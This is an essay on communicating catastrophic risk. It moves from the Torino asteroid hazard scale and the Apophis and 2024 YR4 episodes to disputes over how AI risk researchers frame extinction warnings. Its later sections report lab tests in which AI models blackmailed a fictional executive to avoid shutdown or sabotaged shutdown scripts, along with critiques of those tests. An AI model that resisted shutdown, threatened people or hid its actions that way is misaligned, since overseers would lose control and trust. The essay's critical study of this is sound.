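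The chance of the asteroid 2024 YR4 hitting the Earth in December 2032 peaked at 3.1 per cent in February 2025. Live Science's *'City killer' asteroid will narrowly miss the moon, James Webb Telescope reveals* compares the energy of such an impact to 500 Hiroshima bombs, or about 7.5 megatons.

- Frequency: 7.5^0.8 is about 5, so f = 0.03 / 5 = 0.006 a year, or one such impact roughly every 170 years.
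- Ordinary risk: over the 7.8 years until the encounter, f × T = 0.006 × 7.8 = 0.047.
- Relative risk: 0.031 / 0.047 = 0.66.
- Palermo value: log10(0.66) = −0.18.

Even when its estimated risk peaked, 2024 YR4 was only two-thirds as likely to hit the Earth as some other object of at least the same energy in the same period. It was still worth watching, because a government can prepare for an impact with a known date but not for a random one.

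Asteroid Day's *Asteroids and the Formation of the Solar System* gives a peak Palermo value of 1.10 for the asteroid Apophis, meaning its predicted impact was about 13 times as likely as a random one. Apophis reached level 4 on the Torino scale and 2024 YR4 reached level 3, but their risks relative to random impacts differed by a factor of about 19.

### Why the odds climb before they vanish

When astronomers have followed an asteroid for only a few weeks, they can't predict exactly where it will be on a date years ahead. The possible positions form a long, thin strip. Suppose the strip is about a million kilometres long and runs across the Earth. The Earth is 12,700 km wide, so it covers about one eightieth of the strip. If the asteroid is equally likely to be anywhere along the strip, and we ignore the pull of the Earth's gravity, the chance of an impact is about 1.25 per cent.

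New observations cut the strip in half. If the Earth lies outside the remaining half, the chance of impact drops to zero. If the Earth is still inside, it covers one fortieth of the strip and the chance rises to 2.5 per cent, although the asteroid has not changed course.

Out of eighty asteroids like this one, the chance of impact drops to zero for about forty at the first step and rises to 2.5 per cent for the other forty. It then rises to 5 per cent for twenty of those and to 10 per cent for ten, and in the end one of the eighty hits. The average chance across all eighty stays at 1.25 per cent, so a rise is as likely as a drop at each step and doesn't mean that another rise will follow. But newspapers have little reason to cover the forty that are ruled out at once, so readers mostly hear about the asteroids whose odds keep rising, and three rises in a row look like a trend.

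### Apophis at Christmas

Apophis, then known as 2004 MN4, followed this pattern in less than a week. Astronomers had briefly observed the asteroid, which is about 375 metres wide, in June 2004 and found it again on 18 December. Five days later, NASA's scientists put the chance of an impact on 13 April 2029 at 1 in 300. A group in Pisa, using its own software, estimated 1 in 170, according to SpaceRef. Both estimates put the asteroid at level 2, so the public got the same message even though the estimates differed by almost a factor of two.

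Asteroid 2004 MN4 was the first object to reach level 2 on the Torino scale. In *Near-Earth Asteroid 2004 MN4 Reaches Highest Score To Date On Hazard Scale*, Yeomans, Chesley and Chodas (2004) wrote that the odds of impact "should not be of public concern". The title weakens that reassurance, because a record score is newsworthy whatever the level means.

On 24 December the probability of impact rose to 1.6 per cent, which for an asteroid of this size meant level 4. Yeomans, Chesley and Chodas (2004), in *Near-Earth Asteroid 2004 MN4*, gave this figure and also stated that the asteroid had a better than 98 per cent chance of missing. The odds of impact then rose to 1 in 37. On 27 December two Spacewatch astronomers, Jeff Larsen and Anne Descour, found faint images of the asteroid in pictures taken on 15 March. The extra three months of observations ruled out an impact in 2029.

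The Space Review called the Apophis episode the most extreme case of "Chicken Little" so far, but it did not blame the scientists, who had used their tools properly. Few people were paying attention at Christmas, according to *Asteroid Threat Scale Revised*, so the episode is little guide to how the public would react to a level 4.

### From level 3 to a miss of the Moon

Astronomers discovered 2024 YR4, an asteroid about 60 metres wide, in the last days of 2024. By 27 January 2025 its chance of hitting the Earth had passed 1 per cent, which put it at level 3. *2024 YR4* (2026) explains that the probability kept rising as the strip of possible positions narrowed around the Earth.

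The response followed rules that astronomers had agreed on years earlier. Two days after the asteroid crossed the 1 per cent threshold, the International Asteroid Warning Network notified the United Nations' space office. This was the network's first such warning, according to Space Daily's *On January 27, 2025, asteroid 2024 YR4 crossed the 1% impact-probability threshold* (2026). Under the scale's wording, the asteroid merited attention from the public and officials because the encounter was less than eight years away.

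Newspapers and websites called the asteroid a "city killer". The name describes what could happen but leaves out the odds, an omission Schneider asked scientists to avoid. Live Science also called it the "riskiest asteroid ever", because no other had reached a 3.1 per cent chance of impact. But Apophis is about six times as wide and reached a higher level on the Torino scale. ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 will not impact the Moon* more carefully called it the most dangerous asteroid discovered in the last 20 years.

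By the end of February 2025, new observations had nearly ruled out an impact of asteroid 2024 YR4 on the Earth, but it could still hit the Moon. That April, NASA put the chance of a lunar impact at 4.3 per cent, higher than the chance of an Earth impact had ever been. The Torino scale covers only impacts on the Earth, so astronomers had no level to announce for the Moon. *Observation Timelines for the Potential Lunar Impact of Asteroid 2024 YR4* (2026) estimated that a collision would release about 6.5 megatons and dig a crater a kilometre wide. It would also throw about 100,000 tonnes of debris into space, and a small fraction of that would reach the Earth.

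By then the asteroid was too faint for any telescope except the James Webb Space Telescope, which observed it on 18 and 26 February 2026. On 5 March NASA announced that it would miss the Moon by 21,200 km. The agency explained that the orbit had not shifted and that only its measurement had become more precise, a distinction many readers had missed in 1998. *Asteroid 2024 YR4 Won’t Hit the Moon, New JWST Observations Show* (AAS Nova, 2026) reports a later analysis that puts the distance at 22,900 km, give or take 800 km, and rules out any collision with the Earth in the next hundred years. On 28 September 2026 the news site bdnews24 still ran the headline *Earth is in the clear, but 'city killer' asteroid could still hit the moon* (2026), which that analysis contradicts.

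### Objections to the scale

Chesley and colleagues list several weaknesses in the Torino scale. It gives an impact in 90 days the same level as one in 90 years. It can put nearly identical cases at different levels and very different cases at the same level. It also gives less weight to the largest impacts, and more to smaller ones, than their expected energy justifies. Chesley and colleagues still think its simplicity makes it better for the public, and they did not intend the Palermo scale for public use. In *The Torino Impact Hazard Scale* (2000), Binzel himself conceded that no single number can represent the problem perfectly.

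Marsden objected that a rating should reflect how well astronomers know the orbit. He proposed dividing the time they have tracked an object by the time left until its first possible impact, and ignoring any case where the result is below 0.01. He thought this would have avoided "the silly business" with Apophis, but six months of tracking and 24 years of waiting give about 0.02, which is above his cutoff. The rule would have dismissed his own 1998 warning as "of no conceivable interest", since three months of tracking and more than thirty years of waiting give about 0.008.

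The British researcher Benny Peiser likewise argued that reliable data matter more than probability or size. The probability already partly reflects the quality of the data, since poor data make the strip of possible positions longer and the chance of impact smaller. But a 2 per cent chance that may vanish within days calls for a different response from one that will stand for ten years, and people can't tell from the Torino level alone which they are facing.

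It is uncertain whether the public understands the new wording better. Binzel relied on complaints about the old version, and the revisers consulted astronomers worldwide for nearly a year, but neither of these tested the wording on ordinary readers. A study could describe the same asteroid to two groups, using the old wording for one and the new wording for the other, and ask how worried they are. This test seems worth running because Budescu's readers misjudged the IPCC's words for probabilities. It matters most for levels 1 and 2, which rely on such words, while levels 3 and 4 give a figure.

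### Could nuclear winter or AI have such a scale?

The Torino scale works because astronomers can calculate the probability of an impact, usually get new data quickly, and have organizations that agree on what to publish. The calculations use observed positions and the laws of gravity, and separate teams can check them. Chesley and colleagues warn that the resulting probabilities can be wrong by a factor of ten, though the error is generally much smaller. New data settled the Apophis case within days and the 2024 YR4 case within weeks, at least for the Earth. When a warning is withdrawn that quickly, and everyone knew it probably would be, it should damage trust less than an unexplained false alarm.

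Nuclear winter meets none of these conditions well. Its probability depends partly on the chance of a nuclear war, which nobody can calculate. New data come mostly from better models, and modellers have been arguing about the soot for years. Committees have reviewed the subject but don't issue a running estimate.

A committee could still publish a scale of severity, showing how much cooling would follow from a given amount of soot, without covering the likelihood of war. Sagan could then have used a fixed description for his 100-megaton war, and readers could have looked up the assumptions behind it.

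New data is easier to get for AI, since researchers can test each new system within days. But they have no agreed way to turn a test score into a probability of disaster. The probabilities that some of them state are personal judgements, and the same result can lead one researcher to raise their estimate and another to lower it. There is also no organisation whose estimate both worried and sceptical people would accept.

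Asteroids are also easier to rate on a fixed scale because a warning doesn't change their path. Governments and companies respond to warnings about war and AI, so the danger level could fall because people had acted on a warning, which would then look like a false alarm. Before AI researchers could use a scale like Binzel's, they would have to agree on what evidence should change the level.

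## How AI risk researchers disagree about speaking plainly

Schneider described scientists who feel tempted to leave out their doubts so that people will listen. Some researchers who worry about AI feel tempted to leave out their fears instead. They think AI may kill everyone, but they talk to officials about smaller dangers because they expect their full belief to sound absurd. In the terms of the dam example, this is still omission.

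*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a survey of research directions, lists researchers' difficulty in speaking plainly as a danger in itself. If researchers don't feel able to tell each other and the public what they believe, nobody can assess the risk properly. The survey compares them to climate scientists who may report lower estimates to avoid seeming alarmist.

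### Saying the whole belief

Nate Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of AI far more capable than people. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares (2025) describes a dinner with an elected official at which he urged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest concern anyone raised was that future AIs might help Iran make nuclear material. The official replied that their own, much bigger worry was that AI would improve itself and wipe out humanity, and that this could start within three years.

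Soares concludes that worried people should say what they believe, plainly and without apology. He argues that listeners notice shame, so a speaker who seems embarrassed by her belief teaches them to dismiss it. His advice is about what to say, so she can still be polite, for example by telling a senator that he doesn't have to agree. His test is whether she has named the central danger and said how bad she thinks it is. By that test, "It's worth attention even if the chance is tiny" is evasive if she thinks the chance is one in four, though it would be honest if she thought it was tiny.

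Soares's test covers only half of what Schneider meant by honesty. A speaker can pass it by stating her full alarm, but Schneider's standard also requires her to say why she might be wrong.

Soares also thinks his colleagues get lost in arguments over whether the risk is 25 per cent or over 90, and then sound unsure that the race to build superintelligence is reckless and should stop, even though they agree on this. A commenter working from an estimate of about 25 per cent replied that he couldn't honestly say this without adding how the race should stop, because many ways of stopping it would make things worse. He compared the unqualified claim to Iranian leftists' certainty that the Shah's regime had to end. His belief depends on how the race is stopped, so he would be less honest if he left that condition out.

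In a comment on Soares's post, Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, objected to presenting such beliefs as obvious. He said a listener who doesn't find them obvious may wonder whether the speaker is an ideologue, and may not feel free to ask for her reasons. Soares replied that nobody should pretend to find something obvious when they don't.

### When silence counts as lying

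Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, of the AI company Conjecture, had made a harsher accusation two years earlier in *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* (2023). They had met many people who thought work on human-level AI should stop but publicly backed weaker measures to seem reasonable. Leahy and Alfour call this lying, because the speaker can predict that it will leave people with false beliefs.

Leahy and Alfour's main example was the responsible scaling policy, under which a company goes on building more powerful systems as long as its safety measures keep up. Its supporters called it a "pragmatic middle ground" between a moratorium and doing nothing, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, used it to present a moratorium as an extreme position. Leahy and Alfour argued that everyone who kept quiet about wanting a stop made the people who said so look like a fringe. They accused Paul Christiano,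 a researcher who had worked on these policies, of the "loudest silence" because he hadn't called for a halt, though he has publicly put the chance of doom soon after human-level AI at fifty-fifty.

The first commenter objected that most people don't call this lying, and that "mislead" would have been fairer. He also argued that people can honestly campaign for their second choice, such as a $15 minimum wage, as long as they don't hide that they would prefer $20. A contributor to *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy* agreed that hiding one's beliefs makes honesty harder for others, but thought "lying" and "cowardice" were the wrong words. She had once made the same complaint, but became more sympathetic to people working with government after she moved to Washington.

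Alfour replied in *On Lies and Liars* that he defines a lie as any communication that predictably makes people more wrong about the world or about what the speaker believes. On this definition, the wording matters less than what the audience will conclude. He thinks lying is sometimes acceptable, such as when a murderer asks where your friend is.

The engineer's case shows how much the effect of a modest request can vary. She thinks the dam will probably burst, but asks the council only for yearly inspection reports. Before she asks, the council thinks she is equally likely to be badly worried or mildly concerned. If badly worried engineers ask for so little one time in five, and mildly concerned ones four times in five, the council should now put the chance that she is badly worried at 20 per cent, so her request has misled them. If the council instead knows that badly worried engineers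 ask for so little seven times in ten, the chance drops only to about 47 per cent.

The minimum-wage campaigner is in the second situation, since everyone knows politicians bargain. The AI researchers of 2023 were probably closer to the first, because few legislators knew what they thought in private. In either situation, the engineer can solve the problem by saying, "I would drain the reservoir, but reports would be a start."

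### Evidence that bluntness works

Some of Soares's friends had helped draft SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. By Soares's account, it more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. He had advised the drafters to name the threat of extinction and ask for rules strong enough to avert it. One of them took the veto as proof that this was bad advice, since even the mild bill had been slightly too controversial. Soares noticed that politicians such as Ted Cruz and J.D. Vance were attacking AI regulation as a burden on an ordinary growing industry, and concluded that the message about extinction hadn't reached them. He also suspected that asking for annual reports about the end of the world looked "fishy".

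He admits that the veto fits both views. Shlegeris thought a stricter bill would have been easier to attack, and asked who would have switched sides to support it. Soares replied that, as far as he remembered, he had expected his version to be less likely to pass but better for the public debate, though he allowed that this might be hindsight. The two men are partly judging effectiveness by different standards, Shlegeris by the bill's chance of becoming law and Soares by what it taught politicians about the danger.

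Soares got better evidence when he asked for endorsements of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's founder. Of about seven national security professionals they approached, five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. But most people who work in AI declined to comment, as did most elected officials, some of whom praised it in private. Praising a book doesn't commit anyone to the policy it proposes. Shlegeris also thinks officials have become more receptive almost entirely because AI has improved. Soares answered that staff in Washington were already listening in the summer of 2023, and that the dinner took place in late 2024, before some of the most startling advances.

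Alfour later tried speaking bluntly to British politicians through the campaign group ControlAI. Advisers had told him that politicians could not hear about extinction. In *The Spectre Haunting the AI Safety Community*, Alfour (2026) reports that the group briefed more than 150 lawmakers and that 112 backed its campaign, which names the risk of extinction and calls for binding regulation. He thinks most politicians haven't heard of the danger, and that persuading them is the easiest step once they have.

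A critic in the comments counted only 35 MPs among the 112, about one in twenty of the 650 in the House of Commons. The others sat in the House of Lords or in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish assemblies. The critic looked up five of the MPs at random and found only one, Ben Lake, who had spoken about superintelligence.

The figure is good evidence for Alfour's narrower claim, because the politicians heard about extinction and signed. It is much weaker evidence of what they would do when a vote could hurt them. It also doesn't support his further claim that researchers who test AI systems or work on safety inside companies are avoiding the real work. The critic pointed out that Lake's speech relied heavily on experiments by Apollo, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour.

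Blunt talk can also backfire. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* reports that the Center for AI Safety parted with its new director of public engagement, John Sherman, after little more than two weeks, when clips surfaced of him saying that the right response to the AI race was to burn down the labs. He said he regretted the language. In April 2026 somebody threw a petrol bomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's head, and police arrested a 20-year-old man who had written online about AI and extinction. One case isn't enough to show that such warnings cause violence, and Transformer notes that decades of climate warnings have led to little of it.

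### "Everyone dies"

Yudkowsky had made the book's claim more carefully in *Time* in 2023. In the sentence that Transformer quotes, he limited it to AI built "under present conditions" and wrote "I expect" before the outcome. The book's title omits both qualifications. The text restores the first by limiting the claim to superintelligence built with anything like today's methods, so anyone who reads past the title has to narrow their first understanding of the claim.

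The title is honest by Soares's own test, because the authors are nearly certain. But sincerity doesn't show that a belief is well founded, and many people who share their worry are less certain. One commenter strongly agreed with Soares about speaking without shame but wrote of the title, "I don't believe that position". He suggested that people say instead that there is a real threat and society should do more about it.

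Other researchers' estimates often help less in this dispute than they seem to, because the title is conditional. It is about what happens if somebody builds superintelligence, not how likely that is. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10 per cent. That is compatible with the title. If there were a 15 per cent chance of anyone building superintelligence in that time, and it were nearly certain to kill everyone, the total would be nearly 15 per cent. Christiano's fifty-fifty estimate is harder to reconcile with the title, because he was describing what happens once human-level systems exist.

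Soares advises readers to ask dismissive listeners what they know that the Nobel laureates, laboratory heads and most cited researchers don't. This is a fair reply to somebody who says there is no risk, but a speaker who used it to defend the title would overstate how much these experts agree. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whom worried people cite most, has put the chance of disaster between 10 and 50 per cent.

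### Leading with harms people can see

Other campaigners think extinction is the wrong place to start, whatever its probability. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a forum post by a technology founder from the summer of 2026, accepts that the risk matters but argues for opening with harms such as data centres, jobs and children's AI companions. Message tests, in which extinction came last, support this view. The post also cites turnout. About 300 people came to a London protest that February, the largest yet held by PauseAI, an international group that campaigns on extinction. Around the same time, more than 1,800 people signed a successful petition against a proposed data centre in a small Pennsylvania town. Signing a petition is easier than marching, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable.

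He hopes that people alarmed by an immediate danger will go on to support broader rules. His model is the British campaign after the death of teenager Molly Russell, which began with concern about harmful Instagram posts and ended in a broad online safety law. According to Kiến Thức's *Cựu chuyên gia Anthropic cảnh báo rủi ro AI trước năm 2030*, Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute likewise thinks disputes about data centres and jobs are building support for regulation.

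Sherman, who now runs the AI Risk Network, told Transformer that extinction is his primary concern, but that campaigners "have to take side roads to get to the destination". The commentator Anton Leicht fears that a movement that takes up everybody's complaint may win a moratorium on data centres or a law on child safety but drop extinction along the way. Sherman replies that some rules address both extinction and the other complaints. Independent testing, incident reporting and outside oversight would help against both a harmful chatbot and a system that escapes control, while a ban on one town's data centre would do little about the second.

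A speaker who leads with a harm she cares about less may also mislead people about her reasons. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, commented on Alfour's post that ControlAI's early campaign against deepfakes (fake images or recordings of real people) had exaggerated the harm with selected statistics, and guessed that its real purpose was to slow AI down. Alfour denied that the campaign was misleading and asked which parts of the text had overstated the danger. Motives are hard to establish from outside, but Alfour's own definition of a lie includes giving people a false idea of what the speaker believes, so he can't treat a hidden purpose as harmless.

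One reader who replied to the founder's post thinks extinction risk is "massively overblown". He would join a movement about present harms, but not one focused solely on extinction. If campaigners recruited him by warning about deepfakes and then used his support to press for a halt to AI development, he could fairly complain that they had misled him.

Moore's practical test is whether the speaker could admit what she is leaving out. Sherman told a journalist about his side roads, so he passes. The engineer could tell the town, "I'm most afraid that the dam will burst, but it is already flooding your cellars, so let's start with that." She would keep most of the advantage of emphasizing the nearer harm, and nobody would be surprised later to learn what she feared most.

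### What the sceptics doubt

Sceptics think it is a mistake to ask how best to phrase the alarm before showing that there is good reason for it. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of disagreements about AI risk, traces one such dispute to two sources. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen holds that arguments that AI could cause extinction are untestable and self-contradictory. Yudkowsky answers with a specific account of how an AI could escape control, and treats that moment as the critical test. Yann LeCun, who shared computing's Turing Award with Hinton, says that he, like Andreessen, isn't worried.

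Evidence could count against the fear, despite the charge that nothing could. Laboratory tests have sometimes shown AI systems cheating, hiding it, or avoiding being switched off. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a worried researcher sees an 80 per cent chance that a new system will resist shutdown in such a test, and a sceptic sees a 40 per cent chance. Someone who thinks the two are equally likely to be right should raise the worried researcher's chance of being right from 50 to 67 per cent if the system resists, and lower it to 25 per cent if it doesn't.

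The sceptics have a stronger case about the size of the probability. No such test shows how often a disobedient system would go on to kill everyone, so two people can agree on every result and still give probabilities for that step that differ tenfold. The physicist Max Tegmark says that problems of control are moving from theory into practice, but Kiến Thức, which reports his view, adds that nobody has a reliable way to calculate the chance of extinction. Soares wrote that hardly anyone who had studied the issues thinks the chance is really small. Commenters named the researcher Quintin Pope as an exception, and one remembered him putting it at about 1 per cent.

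In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying that AI developers sincerely fear their work could wipe out humanity before 2030. *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Hubinger confirmed that this is true of Anthropic's staff. Their colleague Samuel Marks added that more senior people tend to be more concerned. A Pentagon official dismissed the warning as a "doom loop".

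These statements are good evidence that the fear is sincere. Senior staff may also be better informed. But people who think AI will be enormously powerful are more likely to join such a company and to stay long enough to become senior. Alfour himself describes how honest newcomers to a group absorb its answers and believe they worked them out alone. He was describing AI companies and ideological groups, but the same could happen among people who fear extinction.

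### Who gains from the warning

Critics outside the field explain the alarm more simply, as a way to sell AI. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) argues that insiders who warn of extinction are telling investors how important their work is. Serazio's *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* (2026) makes a similar case. On this view, warning that AI could destroy humanity implies that it is capable enough to do ordinary office work.

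In *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) argues that AI executives draw attention away from present harms by warning of future ones. He heads journalism at AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that monitors automated decision-making. He contrasts this new strategy with one that American tobacco executives adopted in December 1953, when they met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and decided to answer the evidence against smoking by asking for more research. Other industries copied the tobacco executives' approach.

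His main evidence is what happened in 2023, while European politicians were negotiating the AI Act and discussing discrimination and deepfakes. In March Elon Musk and other executives called for a moratorium on new language models, but none of them observed it. In September Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated a warning of extinction that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had signed. Seconds later she praised voluntary rules that the companies had designed, and within months she was pushing to weaken the Act.

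This fits a strategy, but it also fits sincere fear, because a company head who fears a race may refuse to be the only one who stops. Kayser-Bril himself doubts there was a secret plan and thinks the executives more likely noticed that the story worked and kept telling it. The distraction he describes is also uncertain. The founder's forum post cites experiments by Hoes and Gilardi, with 10,800 people in Britain and the United States, in which reading about extinction didn't make participants less concerned about immediate harms. Politicians with a crowded timetable might react differently.

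The companies deny that their warnings are marketing. The News International's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei fires back at AI 'doom marketing' critics* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Amodei pushed back against critics of "doom marketing", including Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia. Coxon said that he had nothing to gain from raising Anthropic's value because he had left two months before he would have received his shares. Zeteo's *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* notes that he denies a "marketing stunt", but argues that people who can't see inside the laboratories can only wonder.

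The fullest rebuttal is *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), by the blogger Scott Alexander in Astral Codex Ten. He shows that the executives were worried before they had anything to sell. Amodei wasn't working in technology in 2013, when he debated the danger with Yudkowsky. Musk called AI "our biggest existential threat" in 2014, and Altman published a similar warning in February 2015, ten months before he started OpenAI. Alexander adds that academics with no company ties are worried too, and that several people gave up large sums to leave and speak freely. Daniel Kokotajlo, for example, refused to sign a promise not to criticise OpenAI, although it could have cost him $2 million in shares.

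This shows that the companies didn't invent the fear to sell products, but they could still use it, since a person can believe a warning and also profit from it. In the same 2015 text, Altman wrote that ideally regulation would "slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys", which is what a critic would expect from someone about to found a company he would count among the good ones.

A commercial interest doesn't make a warning false. If a company would warn of extinction whether or not the danger were real, its warning isn't evidence either way, and listeners should judge the danger by other evidence rather than conclude that AI is safe. Commercial interest is also a reason to give less weight to reassurances from Huang, who sells chips to AI companies, and LeCun, who runs an AI company.

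Companies' policy requests are easier to check than their motives. American officials complain that AI executives promise prosperity and predict doom at the same time, according to Dir.bg's *Вашингтон към лидерите на ИИ индустрията*, a Bulgarian summary of reporting by Axios. They also object that a safety bill proposed by Anthropic would let federal law override state rules, an approach the company had earlier opposed. Anthropic says it would accept this only if the federal standards were strict enough. Critics can compare the bill with the state laws it would replace to see whether Anthropic, which warns of extinction, would face stricter or looser rules.

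## How AI warnings have been simplified, and how audiences respond

Most people never read what AI researchers write about the dangers of AI. They hear a short version on television or from a friend, usually with the conditions left out. Four of these short versions have shaped much of the public argument, and each has a fuller source that readers can check.

### Half of AI researchers

In March 2023 the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the technology campaigners Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin asked readers of *The New York Times* to imagine boarding a plane when half its engineers say it has a 10 per cent chance of crashing. They were describing a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts. Others shortened the result to say that half of AI researchers see a 10 per cent chance of human extinction.

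AI Impacts had written to more than 4,000 researchers, and about 740 replied. The 10 per cent figure came from roughly 160 of them, who had estimated the chance that people would fail to control advanced AI and that this would cause extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Disempowerment would mean that people survive but no longer decide their own future. The short version therefore presented the answers of about 80 people as the view of half of a profession, and left out an outcome that some of them may have thought more likely than extinction.

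Other respondents got a broader question, about AI advances of any kind leading to the same result, and their median answer was only 5 per cent. These figures are inconsistent, because losing control of AI is one of the ways AI advances could cause such a disaster, so it can't be more likely than all of them combined. The same inconsistency appeared when AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2023 with 2,778 researchers. The median was 10 per cent among the 661 people asked about losing control and 5 per cent among the 1,321 asked the broader question.

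*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) gives the mean answer to the broader question as 16.2 per cent. The mean was so much higher than the median because a minority gave very high figures. A speaker who wants a single number can therefore pick 5, 10 or 16 from the same survey.

Some researchers objected to the questions themselves. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, said he had declined to take part. Some questions required respondents to assume that somebody will eventually build a machine that outperforms people at every task, which not every researcher expects. Tim van Erven took part but regretted it, because the survey never specified how AI would kill everyone. Katja Grace, who led the survey, replied that at least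 one survey ought to find out whether most researchers take the danger seriously. The answers show that many researchers don't find the danger absurd, but they are weak evidence of how large it is because, as Dietterich said, few respondents had carefully analysed it.

Sceptics also use a simplified claim, that only 3 per cent of AI researchers worry about extinction. The figure comes from *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), a University College London survey. In the summer of 2024 the team emailed 99,516 people who had published AI papers and received 4,260 usable replies. They sorted the answers to one question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", into about fifty categories. Malicious use came first, with 10.6 per cent, and existential risk got 3.4 per cent.

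This result is compatible with the other survey. A researcher can see a 5 per cent chance of extinction and still name fake news as her main worry, because she is sure fake news is coming. The result also depends on how answers were categorised. O'Donovan and colleagues counted "alignment and control", "advanced AI", "safety" and "disempowerment" separately from existential risk. The five categories make up as much as 12 per cent of answers in total, although malicious use and misuse together make up about 20. Response rates were low, at 7.6 per cent for the London survey and about 14 per cent for AI Impacts' second, so both surveys may over-represent researchers with strong opinions.

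### A date in a title

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published a scenario called *AI 2027*. In it, AI systems take over AI research during 2027, and in one of the two endings they later kill nearly everybody. Many readers took the title as the date the project expected.

Kokotajlo and his co-authors considered 2027 roughly the most likely single year, but their median dates were later. Kokotajlo's was 2028 when the scenario came out, and some of his co-authors gave later dates. In November 2025 he said he now told people "around 2030", with a lot of uncertainty. The group moved its dates earlier again in the spring of 2026, after AI systems improved faster than it had assumed.

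The most likely year and the median can be far apart. Suppose a forecaster gives a 5 per cent chance that AI takes over AI research before 2027, 15 per cent that it does so in 2027, 12 per cent in 2028, 10 per cent in 2029 and 8 per cent in 2030, with the rest spread thinly over later years. Her most likely year is 2027, but her median, the date by which she gives it an even chance, is the end of 2030. She also thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that it won't have happened by the end of 2027.

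If 2027 ends without the events described in *AI 2027*, the forecasts published with it will not have been proved wrong, but a headline writer who sees the title will say they failed. Choosing one year was reasonable, since a story with dates is easier to criticise than a vague warning. The title still fails the same test as Sagan's 100-megaton war, because a reader who goes on to the forecasts has to take back what she had concluded about the date.

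### Blackmail and sabotage in the laboratory

Researchers say an AI system is "scheming" when it hides what it is doing from its developers while it works towards a different goal. In 2025 much of the news about scheming came from tests in invented situations. In the most famous, Anthropic gave AI systems access to the emails of a fictional company, which revealed that an executive was having an affair and was about to shut the system down. In one version of the test, Claude Opus 4, Anthropic's own model, threatened to expose the affair in 96 per cent of runs. Headlines reported that AI resorts to blackmail. In its report, Anthropic added that it had deliberately left the models few options other than failure or harm, and that it knew of no such case in real use.

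That July Christopher Summerfield and other researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute compared research on AI scheming with the experiments of the 1960s and 1970s that seemed to show apes learning human language. The ape researchers had relied on striking anecdotes and too readily credited the animals with human abilities. When one of them, Herbert Terrace, reviewed films of his chimpanzee Nim, he found that Nim was mostly copying his teachers' signs. Summerfield's group saw similar faults in research on scheming, including too few comparison conditions, no clear theory of what scheming is, and words such as "pretend" that assume the conclusion.

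A dispute from the same summer shows how a comparison condition can suggest a different explanation for a result. Palisade Research had reported that some OpenAI models sabotaged a script meant to shut them down. Two researchers at Google DeepMind repeated the test with an added instruction that the shutdown took priority over finishing the task, and the sabotage stopped. They concluded that the models had been following ambiguous instructions, not trying to survive. Palisade then tested more models with clearer instructions and reported that a few still interfered with the shutdown.

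Defenders of contrived tests also compare them to crash tests, where nobody objects that the wall is artificial. This is a good answer if the test is meant to find out what a system can do under pressure, but a poor one to Summerfield's group, which was asking why the system did it. Part of the objection is about reporting. A statement that a model made threats in a scenario built to tempt it is accurate and fits in a headline, while "AI resorts to blackmail" leaves out the scenario.

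### "Too dangerous to release"

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that could continue a piece of writing from its opening lines. It published only a small version at first because it feared that people would use the full one to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations. Newspapers summed up the decision as "too dangerous to release", and people remember that phrase better than OpenAI's reasons. OpenAI released the full model that November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. Critics now cite GPT-2 as a failed prediction of catastrophe, although OpenAI's concern was spam and similar misuse.

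Critics accuse people who warn about AI of repeatedly raising false alarms. At a *New York Times* conference in December 2024, the columnist Kevin Roose said that people were starting to discount the warnings because systems "keep being released and keep not ending the world". But critics rarely name a dated prediction of catastrophe that failed. Geoffrey Hinton said in 2023 that AI might surpass people within 5 to 20 years, so nobody can call that forecast wrong before 2043.

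More often, critics cite proposals for strict rules on models above a certain size. Some of the size thresholds now look much too low, and some proposals would have covered models that anyone could already download. These proposals are precautions rather than predictions. Still, someone who hears "we need emergency rules for this" and then uses the product for two years without incident has some reason to trust the next request less, and a forecast that nobody can check until 2043 does little to restore that trust.

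On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave only selected organisations access to the model, for computer security work. Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model* notes that no major developer had withheld a model as too dangerous since GPT-2. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* argues that the evidence of danger was much better for Mythos than for GPT-2, because Mythos had found thousands of security flaws in operating systems and browsers. Security experts agreed that this mattered, though some doubted the most alarming claims.

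Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longstanding critic of the AI companies, renewed the old charge in *The revenge of Claude Mythos* after Anthropic put a version with added guardrails on general sale. He wrote that Anthropic had "played the media like a fiddle". He has a point if the company meant that nobody should ever sell such a model, but the four-word label could also mean that the model was too dangerous without safeguards. In that case, selling it with safeguards is consistent, and the argument should be about whether they work.

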